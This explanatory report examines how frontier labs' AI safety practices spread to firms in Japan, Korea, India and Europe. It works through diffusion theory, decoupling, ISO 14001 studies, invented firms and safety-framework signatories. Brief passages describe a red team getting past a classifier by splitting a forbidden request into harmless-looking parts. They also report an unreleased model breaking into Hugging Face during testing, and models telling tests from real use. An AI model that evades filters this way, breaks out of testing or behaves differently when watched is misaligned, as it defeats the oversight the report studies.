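# How AI safety practice spreads from frontier labs to firms in Japan, Korea, India and Europe

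## The practices and the firms that take them up

AI safety practice is the set of tests, written policies and technical protections that developers use to keep advanced AI models from causing serious harm. Much of it took shape after 2023 at a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of these labs are American, though Google DeepMind is based in London and has an American owner. Firms in Japan, Korea, India and Europe have since adopted parts of this practice. Some signed international pledges, some followed a government guideline or a law, and many bought a model that an American lab had already tested and fitted with filters.

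The labs' safety policies focus on rare and very large harms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies and lists the three dangers they cover most often: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that speed up AI research itself. The policies give less room to other harms, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). But a bank in Mumbai has more reason to fear a chatbot that leaks customer data than one that designs a virus, so some of the practices it could import from the labs address risks that are not its main concern.

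### From test to release

Frontier labs start a release decision with evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. In biology, a lab may ask the model expert-written questions or run an uplift trial, which compares how far novices get on a task with and without the model. Anthropic ran uplift trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, which the labs call elicitation, because a dangerous model can look safe if they don't.

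Labs decide in advance which scores matter by setting a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer promises to add safeguards or halt. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI has two levels. At "High" it must have safeguards in place before it deploys the model, and at "Critical" it must have them during development. A company sets out its thresholds and their consequences in a document called a frontier safety framework.

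Safeguards are the measures that lower the risk. A lab can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can add classifiers, smaller programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and filter out what they identify as harmful. It can also guard the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters. Red teaming tests these safeguards by attacking them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines it as dedicated people or teams actively looking for vulnerabilities, limitations and chances for misuse. Some of the attackers are outsiders. Anthropic pays members of the public who get past its filters, and according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it reached its goal of building an in-house method that finds at least as much as all those participants combined.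 Finally, the lab publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests and the safeguards.

A hypothetical release shows how the steps connect. A lab has trained a model called Heron, and its framework sets a threshold for helping a biology graduate produce a known pathogen. Heron answers 74% of a set of laboratory questions correctly, while specialists average 70%. In a small trial, volunteers with Heron write better plans than volunteers with a search engine, but each group has only twenty people. The lab cannot tell whether Heron has crossed the threshold, so it acts as if it has. It trains Heron to refuse, adds a classifier and restricts access to the weights. The red team then gets past the classifier by splitting a forbidden request into six harmless-looking ones. The lab retrains the classifier, the red team tries again and mostly fails, and staff write up why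 they think the remaining risk is acceptable. The lab releases the system card with the model. If the red team had kept getting through, the lab would have had to hold Heron back under its framework.

The steps lose most of their value if any one is missing. The 74% figure means little without a threshold to compare it with, and nobody knows whether the classifier works until a red team has tested it.

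In practice, evaluations seldom give a clear answer about how risky a model is. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the same tests are too weak to show that it is high. The company had activated stricter safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, and Bengio and colleagues report that several developers took similar precautions that year. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

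In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By 1 September, when *Path to Astra* appeared, the company believed that Astra met the threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to get that label. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that one of the safeguards, new monitoring of the model's internal activity, takes about 20% more computing power. OpenAI had not been running that monitoring on another unreleased model, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The company had underestimated what that model could do.

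### The main texts and the bodies behind them

Five texts did most to carry these practices beyond the companies that devised them.

| Date | Text | Who stands behind it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | US government and seven companies at first | Voluntary pledge |
| September 2023 | First frontier safety framework | Anthropic | Company policy |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima code | The G7 governments | Voluntary code for developers |
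| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Sixteen companies at first, later twenty | Voluntary pledge to publish frameworks |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission | Voluntary route to complying with a binding law |

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had one. Naver, the Korean internet company, was the only one of them headquartered in Japan, Korea, India or the European Union.

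Anthropic meant other companies to copy its policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which labs match each other's good practices to win staff, customers and favourable press. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then take much more interest in it. Anthropic is not a neutral source on its own influence, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, also conclude that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. This mechanism depends on companies competing for the same researchers or customers, which a lab in San Francisco and an insurer in Osaka rarely do, so it probably explains OpenAI's behaviour better than the insurer's. Public bodies do more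 to spread safety practices to firms that don't compete with the labs.

Standards organisations turn general expectations into requirements that an auditor can check. ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations, write international standards for AI through a joint committee. CEN and CENELEC write European ones. NIST, an American government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk that companies use well beyond the United States.

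AI safety institutes are government bodies that test models and write guidance on testing. Britain founded one in 2023, the year it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) stresses that Britain founded the institute while declining to regulate the development of frontier models. The United States, Japan, Korea and India also set up institutes. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for testing models but also enforces the law.

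### Three kinds of receiving firm

Some of the firms that take up these practices train their own models, including Naver and LG AI Research in Korea, NTT in Japan, Sarvam AI in India and Mistral AI in France. Others build services on models that someone else trained. These include LY Corporation, which runs the LINE messaging app in Japan, the Indian software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, and SAP in Germany. By far the largest group only uses AI. For instance, the Japanese bank MUFG and the Spanish bank BBVA have bought ChatGPT for their staff. These groups overlap. Kakao, the Korean messaging company, trains its own models and also offers ChatGPT inside its app.

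A firm that trains its own model can, in principle, do everything the lab did with Heron. It can test the model before teaching it to refuse, change the training, guard the weights and hold back the release. The difference is how close its models are to being dangerous. If they are well behind the frontier, a threshold for biological weapons is very easy to adopt because none of them is near it. The same threshold becomes much more restrictive once the models improve. Safeguards also take up a larger share of a small budget, and a fifth more computing power for monitoring is a lot to ask of a company already short of chips.

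Suppose an Indian software company builds a hospital booking assistant on Heron. It gets the refusal training and the classifier along with the model. These are inherited safeguards, protections that a firm has only because the model it bought or downloaded already contains them. The company did not set the threshold and cannot repeat the biology tests on the version of Heron from before the refusal training. Its own red team has to check whether a caller can get at another patient's records and whether the assistant gives dosing advice when someone asks in Tamil. The lab never tested for these problems, since it had no hospital in mind.

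If the company instead downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, it does not get any filters that the original developer ran on its own servers. The model's trained refusals are included in the download, but they may not last, because Bengio and colleagues cite many experiments in which simple modifications to a model got around its safeguards. A company that retrains a downloaded model on its own data therefore takes on part of the developer's safety work.

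The hospital only uses the assistant, so for it almost all of these practices become matters of purchasing and internal rules. It can read the system card before signing a contract and ask the supplier about red teaming. The safeguards it controls itself are measures such as having a nurse check each booking and setting a rule on what staff may type in.

The model maker, the software company and the hospital can all truthfully report that they "do red teaming" and mean different things. The model maker may have tested a model's knowledge of pathogens, the software company may have attacked a booking system, and the hospital may have only put a red-teaming requirement in a tender. But the hospital depends on work it cannot see, and Bengio and colleagues note that companies along this chain share little information, which makes it hard to tell which risks are the most likely.

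### Revisions at the source

The practices that these firms copy change over time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3 of its policy. The new version dropped the commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place, and changed some of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards already in force and added a published list of non-binding safety goals and regular public Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models.

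Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause because it reasoned that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace. Williams and Freund largely accepted this argument but feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. A firm abroad may also face the opposite risk, because if it took its wording from the 2024 text, it may still be committed to a pause that Anthropic has dropped.

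Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated AI research. Until February 2026, the next threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced this with a model that could compress two years of past progress into one. By July, in version 3.4, the test was whether models could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or whether the pace of AI progress had doubled for reasons that plausibly included automation. Version 3.4 was the ninth version of the policy in under three years and the fifth in 2026.

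Even a reviewer with inside access can disagree with the company about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted, based on extensive non-public data, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

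OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that at the end of November Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Naver or Mistral could copy either step, but a firm that buys its model has no training run to postpone.

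## How to tell that a practice has spread, and how deeply it has been adopted

Two companies can take the same step for unrelated reasons, so the resemblance alone does not show that a practice has spread from one to the other. If Mistral put off a training run next year to secure its weights, it might be copying Anthropic, but it might also be responding to a break-in of its own, or be short of chips and using the wait to improve security.

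Social scientists use the word diffusion for spread in the strict sense. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, set out to explain why so many countries freed their markets and took up democracy in the late twentieth century. For them, a policy diffuses when one government's decisions systematically depend on what other governments decided earlier, even if an international organisation or a private company carries the influence. The definition works for firms too. A practice has diffused to a firm if earlier adoption elsewhere made the firm more likely to adopt it, other things being equal:

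P(A | E, X) > P(A | not E, X)

Here A is adoption by the firm, E is earlier adoption by somebody whose example or demands could reach the firm, and X is everything else that influences the decision, such as the firm's size, its industry and events that affect everyone.

In a hypothetical group of forty Korean software companies, twenty sell to banks that have started asking for red-team reports, and twelve of those twenty now run red-team exercises. Five of the twenty that sell to other customers also do. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about five of the twelve would have started anyway and the other seven started because of the banks, though nobody could tell which seven.

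### Other reasons for doing the same thing

Simmons and colleagues start from the assumption that each government decides alone, based on its own conditions, and ask researchers to show that this cannot explain the timing of adoption. For AI safety, independent invention is a serious rival explanation. Banks were paying people to attack their computer systems long before they had chatbots. A bank could ask the same people to attack its new chatbot without getting the idea from a lab, so there would be little reason to credit a lab such as Anthropic.

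A shared cause can also make firms act alike at the same time. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employers in Osaka and Munich faced the same new risk that staff might paste confidential files into it. They could write nearly identical rules without having read each other's. If some firms react faster than others, a shared cause can produce the S-shaped curve that is often taken as a sign of diffusion, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off.

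Regulation is harder to classify. If a ministry requires red teaming because its officials admired what the labs were doing, the practice has spread from the labs through the ministry. If the ministry was responding to a domestic data leak, its rule is a shared cause of the firms' adoption, and the practice hasn't spread from the labs. Firms that comply look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to find out where the ministry got its rule.

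Labs can also adopt practices that began elsewhere. METR came up with the idea of frontier safety frameworks, and the military and computer-security fields used red teaming before AI labs did. The G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code during Japan's presidency, so a Japanese company and an American lab that both follow it may each have taken it from the G7 rather than from each other. A lab might also add a test for dosing advice in Tamil because an Indian hospital complained about it.

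### Four ways a practice travels

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

Coercion means that a stronger party changes what a weaker one stands to gain or lose. A European carmaker that refuses to buy an assistant from any supplier without a red-team report is coercing its suppliers, even if it asks politely. To show coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, establish that they wanted this particular practice and find out how they applied the pressure. If the International Monetary Fund pushed countries to privatise, the countries most dependent on its loans should have privatised most readily. Similarly, the suppliers that sell most to the carmaker should be the first to produce reports.

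Competitive pressure to adopt a practice comes from direct rivals. A Korean developer might publish a safety framework because its rival for a bank's contract has just published one. Simmons and colleagues criticise studies that measure this pressure by a country's general openness to trade, and want studies to compare the country's choices with those of its actual competitors. They cite Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, who found that developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their closest competitors had signed. A researcher studying the Korean developer would therefore learn more from who else bid for the contract than from the developer's total exports.

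Firms learn from each other when they treat other firms' choices as evidence about what works. A Japanese company might install a classifier after reading test results in which a similar one stopped most attacks. If firms are learning, adoption should rise after good results and fall after bad ones. They can still learn the wrong lesson. Lee and Strang found that rich countries responded strongly to evidence that cutting public employment helped the economy, but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. Learning is probably harder in AI safety than in economic policy, because it is seldom clear whether a safeguard made the difference.

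Firms can emulate a practice without evidence that it works. An Indian software company might set up a responsible AI board because respected AI companies have one. Expert communities and peers the adopter identifies with can make a practice seem proper. Simmons and colleagues describe a study by Strang and Chang of treaties guaranteeing welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but ratification led to more welfare spending only in developed countries, because developing countries lacked the money. Simmons and colleagues are reluctant to call this bad faith. A small AI developer that signs a pledge it cannot yet afford to carry out may deserve the same patience, at least for a while.

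DiMaggio and Powell proposed in 1983 that three kinds of pressure make organisations in the same field grow alike. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews how the idea has developed since. Coercive pressure comes from the state or from others on whom an organisation depends, as when a law requires a developer to document its tests. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, as when a start-up in Lyon does not know what a good risk policy contains and borrows OpenAI's categories. Normative pressure comes largely from professions, as when security engineers who learned to attack systems in one job expect to do so in the next.

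The two schemes overlap only partly. Mimetic pressure covers parts of both learning and emulation, and DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures don't include competition for customers as a separate category. Researchers have studied mimetic pressure the most, and Boxenbaum and Jonsson suggest that one reason is that it is easier to study with quantitative methods. So the number of studies that find imitation is a poor guide to how much of the spread of practices it explains.

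### Dates, wording, people and customers

Four kinds of evidence help to show whether a practice spread and by which route. Dates are the easiest kind to find, but also the easiest to misread. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic published its own and in the same month as the Seoul commitments. That timing fits imitation and government pressure about equally well.

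Shared wording is stronger evidence, especially when the wording is unusual. Two firms with no connection may both use the phrase "risk-based approach", since it might appear in any government guideline. A threshold defined by the work of an entry-level remote researcher, however, points to an old version of Anthropic's policy. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence still, because two firms rarely make the same mistake independently, although both may have copied it from a consultant.

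People carry practices when they change jobs. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study by Still and Strang of how an elite bank learned from other companies. The bank chose practices from prestigious firms and from firms where it had recruited executives. If a company in Seoul hires a red-teamer from OpenAI in March and runs its first red-teaming exercise in June, the new employee plausibly brought the practice. A researcher would also need to check whether the company had already decided to run the exercise and hired someone to do it, in which case the decision led to the hire.

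A firm's exposure to customers and regulators helps to show which mechanism is at work. Under coercion, the firms that depend on a demanding customer or fall under a new rule should adopt the practice first. Under competition, a firm should adopt it soon after its rivals do, and under learning, soon after good results become known. Emulation is likely when none of these patterns holds and the firm copies whoever has the most prestige. The mechanisms still overlap. A Spanish bank that follows its supplier's safety advice may trust the supplier's expertise, or its contract may leave it no choice, and the bank's own managers might disagree about which reason applied.

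How a practice reaches a firm also affects what the firm does after adopting it. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite research suggesting that organisations under strong coercive pressure are more likely to adopt a practice in name only, especially if they distrust whoever applies the pressure. Companies with close ties to a government that may be watching them are less likely to adopt in name only, so pressure seems to work better when somebody checks. Late adoption is another warning sign, though a rough one. Westphal and Zajac found that American companies that introduced long-term pay plans for chief executives late, once the plans had become expected, were less likely to use them than early adopters were. But Kennedy and Fiss later found that early and late adopters alike hoped for both better performance and a better reputation.

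### Five levels of adoption

If a firm copies a lab's policy word for word but changes nothing else, the policy has clearly spread, but the firm has adopted it only shallowly. Depth of adoption should therefore be measured separately from spread, on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the firm has taken up | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Term | The vocabulary | "Red teaming" in speeches, brochures and job advertisements |
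| Document | A written commitment | A dated policy with thresholds, duties and a version history |
| Organisation | People, money and authority | A budget, and a named person who can stop a release |
| Operation | The work itself | Test results for a particular model, attack logs, a release that changed after a test |
| Effect | A lower risk | Fewer successful attacks or incidents than the firm would otherwise have had |

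The scale applies to one practice at a time. A company may run excellent red-team exercises but have only a written sentence about protecting its model weights, and an average of the two would be meaningless. A firm also doesn't have to pass through the levels in order, because engineers often start doing something useful before anyone writes a policy about it.

At the operation level, the strongest evidence of adoption is a decision that changed because of a test. If no result could have delayed a release or altered a filter, the tests are mostly for show, however many the firm runs. A record showing that a failed test delayed a release by two weeks is better evidence than a long description of the testing programme.

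Effect is the hardest level to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Inherited safeguards make that comparison harder, because someone would have to attack the model with and without the firm's additions to find out whether its safety team had contributed anything. The labs also have trouble establishing effect, and Anthropic cannot prove it either, so it would be unfair to dismiss a firm in Pune for lacking proof.

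The levels also become harder to observe further down the table. Anyone can search an annual report for a term, but companies keep attack logs private, often for good reasons. A researcher who relies on public documents will therefore find many terms and policies but little evidence of operation, whatever the firms are doing. The researcher should record a practice with no public evidence as "unknown", and change that to "no" only if interviews, audits or inspections show that the practice is absent.

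### Decoupling and local adaptation

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic explanation of why formal policy and daily work diverge. Organisations adopt certain offices, programmes and procedures because society regards them as marks of a proper organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. But general rules often fit particular circumstances badly, and different rules conflict, so an organisation that enforced them all strictly would mainly record its own inconsistencies. Organisations therefore resort to what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling: they keep the formal structure, let people work as they see fit and avoid looking too closely at the results.

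Meyer and Rowan list some signs of decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, inspection becomes a ritual, and goals shift from results to activities: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." The arrangement depends on what they call a logic of confidence, in which everyone inside and outside the organization assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly. That assumption is hardest to maintain where outsiders can judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, and a court can condemn it, but they can't do the same to a high school graduate. AI safety is also hard for outsiders to judge. A buyer can see whether a chatbot answers questions, but has little idea whether it would withstand a determined attacker next month, so the theory would predict a good deal of decoupling.

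Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, extended the concept by distinguishing a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. A lab with a policy–practice gap promises to test whether each model can help with pathogens, then skips the tests. A lab with a means–ends gap runs the tests, but they do nothing to reduce the danger. On the five-level scale, the first lab falls short of operation, while the second reaches operation but not effect. An auditor who compares a firm's documents with its conduct can catch skipped tests but may approve useless ones. Bromley and Powell see growing pressure on organisations to follow their written policies. That pressure could narrow the policy–practice gap without narrowing the means–ends gap.

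Decoupling, a gap between a firm's policy and its practice, can arise without any intent to deceive. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units produced their own responses without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intended and sometimes just emerged. For example, a head office in Paris could publish a sincere AI policy that its subsidiary in Bangalore has never worked out how to apply. This looks the same as lying from outside, but it needs a different remedy, which is more to give the subsidiary staff and instructions than to investigate it.

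A firm may also change a practice because its circumstances are different, and this is easy to mistake for decoupling. Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that organisations adapt practices to their local setting even when they fully believe in them, and that some cannot reproduce the original exactly. The Indian company that built a hospital booking assistant on Heron would be sensible to leave the virus tests to the lab and red-team the assistant in Tamil instead. It would be decoupling if it dropped the virus tests, added nothing and kept advertising its red teaming.

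An altered practice is a real adaptation if it still deals with a risk that the firm has. A firm adapting in good faith should be able to say which risk the original practice addressed, why that risk is absent or someone else's responsibility, and what it does about its own risks. Cost is another hint, because real adaptation sometimes makes a practice more expensive, for instance when a firm has to pay for testers in six languages. If every local change saves money, readers should want to see the reasons.

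### Three invented firms

Falkenried is an imaginary company in Hamburg that makes software for insurance claims. It buys access to an American model and has never trained one. Its fourteen-page safety framework has thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research, and a promise to pause training if it cannot secure its weights. Whole paragraphs match a lab's policy, so the policy has clearly spread, but only at the document level. Falkenried has no weights to secure and no training to pause, so it can keep its promises without doing anything. Nobody has checked whether the software wrongly rejects claims or leaks medical files. A two-line rule that no model update goes live until staff have tried it on 500 old claims would do more than the framework to protect customers.

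Tamarind, in Pune, runs a chat assistant for small loans. It has no AI policy or safety board, and its staff don't use the phrase "red teaming". Every Friday two engineers try to make the assistant reveal other people's balances, in Hindi, Marathi and English, and they can stop an update if they succeed. Last month they held one back for nine days. On a fixed set of 200 attacks, the number that succeed has fallen from 31 to 4. Tamarind has reached operation and probably effect, though its engineers wrote the attacks themselves and may have missed others.

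Falkenried would score well in a survey of published policies, and Tamarind would score zero. Still, Tamarind's practice could vanish if the two engineers left. Customers also have no promise to hold the company to, which may be one reason its managers have never written one. It is also unclear whether Tamarind belongs in a study of diffusion. It does if the engineers got their methods from the labs' papers. If they simply kept using methods from ten years of fighting payment fraud, the practice is deep but did not spread from the labs.

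Hoshikawa, in Osaka, sells a tutoring app for children aged ten to fifteen, also built on a purchased model. It has a policy, a safety team and a budget. The team hired biologists, asked the model 3,000 questions about pathogens in Japanese and published the results, which were excellent. Hoshikawa's conduct matches its documents. But its users are far more likely to ask about self-harm or to confide in the tutor late at night, and the team has tested neither. This is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe. The biology questions had a little value, since the supplier may have tested less thoroughly in Japanese than in English, but spending nearly all of the budget on them was a poor choice for these users.

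### What happened with ISO 14001

Environmental management offers better data on what happens after firms adopt a standard. To be certified under ISO 14001, which ISO launched in 1996, a plant has to review its environmental practices, write and carry out a plan, assign responsibilities and have a procedure for correcting problems. It does not have to show that it pollutes less. Certificates for AI management systems are based on a similar idea, so the older standard gives some indication of what AI certification might achieve.

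Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested whether certification improved American plants' compliance with the law. Their sample had 3,709 facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. For each plant, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance. Well-run plants might be more likely both to seek a certificate and to obey the law, which would make a simple comparison misleading. They therefore first estimated how likely each plant was to become certified, using its past violations, inspections, size, emissions and surroundings, and then estimated the effect of certification with a correction for that selection.

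Certification reduced the share of months out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or almost two months out of the twenty-four. This is a large effect, since the average for all the plants was 11.4%. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a standard error of 3.4 points, so plausible values for the reduction range from about a week to about three and a half months.

The correction for selection also relies partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its legal record only by influencing whether it joins. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption because American clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting and seldom directly limit the quantities emitted, and they got similar results when they relaxed it. Timing is another limitation, because a plant certified late in 2001 counts as certified even though most of the months measured came before. In a second paper,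 *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied over 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones also reduced their emissions more than others.

Other studies found no benefit from ISO 14001 certification, or none beyond that of an uncertified management system. Yin and Schmeidler (2008) list several of them in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* They suspected that the certificate covered very different behaviour, which everyone was treating as the same, so they surveyed all the certificate holders in the United States. Some had built the standard into their daily work, while others had done much less. Plants that had integrated it more were more likely to report that their environmental performance had improved and to credit the certificate. So were plants that set performance goals and measured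 progress towards them, which the standard leaves to their discretion.

These were the plants' own reports, and managers who have worked hard on a system have reasons to believe in it. Aravind and Christmann (2011) come closer to a direct test because they compared uncertified facilities with certified ones that had implemented the standard well and certified ones that had not. As Ferron Vilchez (2016) recounts, firms that had put little time or money into maintaining their systems performed no differently from firms without the standard. Facilities that implemented it well outperformed uncertified ones, but certification made no significant difference across the whole sample. Careful plants may also have been cleaner for other reasons. Size may matter too. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) examined toxic releases by American makers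 of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging adoption might be an effective policy for large firms.

These findings can be reconciled. Potoski and Prakash knew which plants had a certificate but had no measure of how seriously each plant took it, so their estimate averages plants that changed a great deal with plants that changed very little. That average could be positive in one sample and close to zero in another, depending on the mix. On the five-level scale, a certificate is firm evidence of a document and some evidence of organisation. Any effect seems to depend on operation, which the certificate doesn't reliably show.

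Audits may partly explain why ISO 14001 worked better than some other voluntary schemes. Potoski and Prakash point to Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme that also asked members to adopt a management system but did not appear to reduce their pollution. Electric utilities that volunteered for a government climate programme cut their carbon dioxide emissions no more than those that stayed out. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that ISO 14001 did better because outside auditors made cheating harder and the required systems helped plants notice violations they had committed out of ignorance. They had no direct evidence for either explanation. If they are right, a pledge that no outsider checks should have less effect than an audited certificate, even if the pledge is worded more strictly.

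The warning about certificates applies well to AI, because an AI management system is also a set of procedures that outsiders cannot easily observe, and firms seek certificates for it partly to reassure customers. The encouraging result applies less well. Potoski and Prakash could look up each plant's legal record month by month, and American law made large polluters report their emissions, but AI researchers have no comparably complete record of failures at thousands of firms. The plants were also all in the United States, which had only 1,645 of the world's more than 36,000 certified facilities in 2001. Firms that adopt a standard where it is rare may be more committed than firms that adopt it where every competitor has it.

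A factory also produces its own pollution, whereas a firm that buys a model inherits much of its safety from the supplier. If a study found fewer harmful answers at certified firms, the reason might only be that those firms could afford better models. The model may also change several times while the certificate is valid, which is more often than a factory's equipment usually changes.

A more basic difficulty is that the severe harms the labs' policies focus on are too rare to count. Suppose each firm had a one in a thousand chance per year of contributing to a disaster. Among 151 firms over two years, the expected number of disasters would be 0.3. The most likely result would be no disasters even without any safety practice, so the sample couldn't show the effect of a practice that removed the risk completely. Researchers therefore have to use substitute measures, such as the share of attacks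 that get through a filter, and these are only as good as the attacks used in the test.

Harms such as leaked records and wrong dosing advice happen often enough to count, so researchers could run a study like Potoski and Prakash's on a few hundred firms that use the same underlying model, if the firms agreed to open their incident logs. The researchers would have to ask each firm when a test last changed a release, as well as whether it had a certificate.

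## Frontier safety frameworks written outside the United States

Safety frameworks are easier to trace than most of the labs' practices, because outsiders can date them and compare their texts. By the end of 2025, three companies based outside the United States had published one: Naver in Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. All three had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge the British and Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024.

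### What the companies promised in Seoul

Each signatory promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The text, reprinted in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leaves the details to the company but lists what the framework must cover. The company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It must describe the safeguards that will keep the risk below those thresholds, including security for unreleased weights, and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds. It also promises to assign responsibility for this work, fund it and report on it publicly.

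A company could sign these commitments and still have little to do. They apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer two years behind could fairly conclude that none of its models qualified. A company may also define a threshold by the setting in which a model is used rather than by its capabilities, though it should be possible to assess whether the model has crossed it. The commitments do not provide for an inspector or for penalties.

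### Nine signatories and three frameworks

Nine of the twenty signatories are headquartered outside the United States. The table shows what each had delivered, based mostly on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks.

| Company | Home | Signed | Delivered | Date of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Korea | May 2024 | Framework in June 2024, replaced in July 2026 | July 2026 |
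| Samsung Electronics | Korea | May 2024 | A safety framework for on-device AI only | December 2025 |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Framework | December 2025 |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | Framework | December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | None | December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | None | December 2025 |
| Zhipu AI | China | May 2024 | None | December 2025 |
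| 01.AI | China | Later | None | December 2025 |
| MiniMax | China | Later | None | December 2025 |

No Japanese or Indian company signed the pledge, and the only signatory from the European Union, Mistral, had not published a framework by the end of 2025. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published one by then, compared with three of the other nine. If location made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in fifteen. This suggests that location may matter, but the signatories volunteered, so they are not a random sample of companies.

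Companies seem to have treated the French summit as a deadline for publishing frameworks, and little happened after it. METR (2025) listed twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December.

Samsung's document meets the commitments only partly, at best. A model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to match the most advanced ones, so it probably falls outside the commitments altogether. The three Chinese companies are a different case because China has its own pledges. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how seventeen leading Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to red-team their models and assess them before release. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for other developers to adopt, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red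 lines" for unacceptable risk. A Chinese firm missing from METR's list could therefore still be doing some of the same safety work.

The frameworks from G42 and Cohere have little in common. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, set thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks. A model reaches one biological threshold if it enables someone with only an introductory background in biology to develop a biological weapon, which is close to the American labs' wording. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, wrote about malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Those risks probably matter more to Cohere's customers than pandemics do, but a framework built around them only partly fulfills a pledge about severe risks.

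### Naver's first framework, step by step

Naver (2024) dated its *AI Safety Framework* 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit. The framework covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. Naver defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and its main example of misuse is biochemical weapons.

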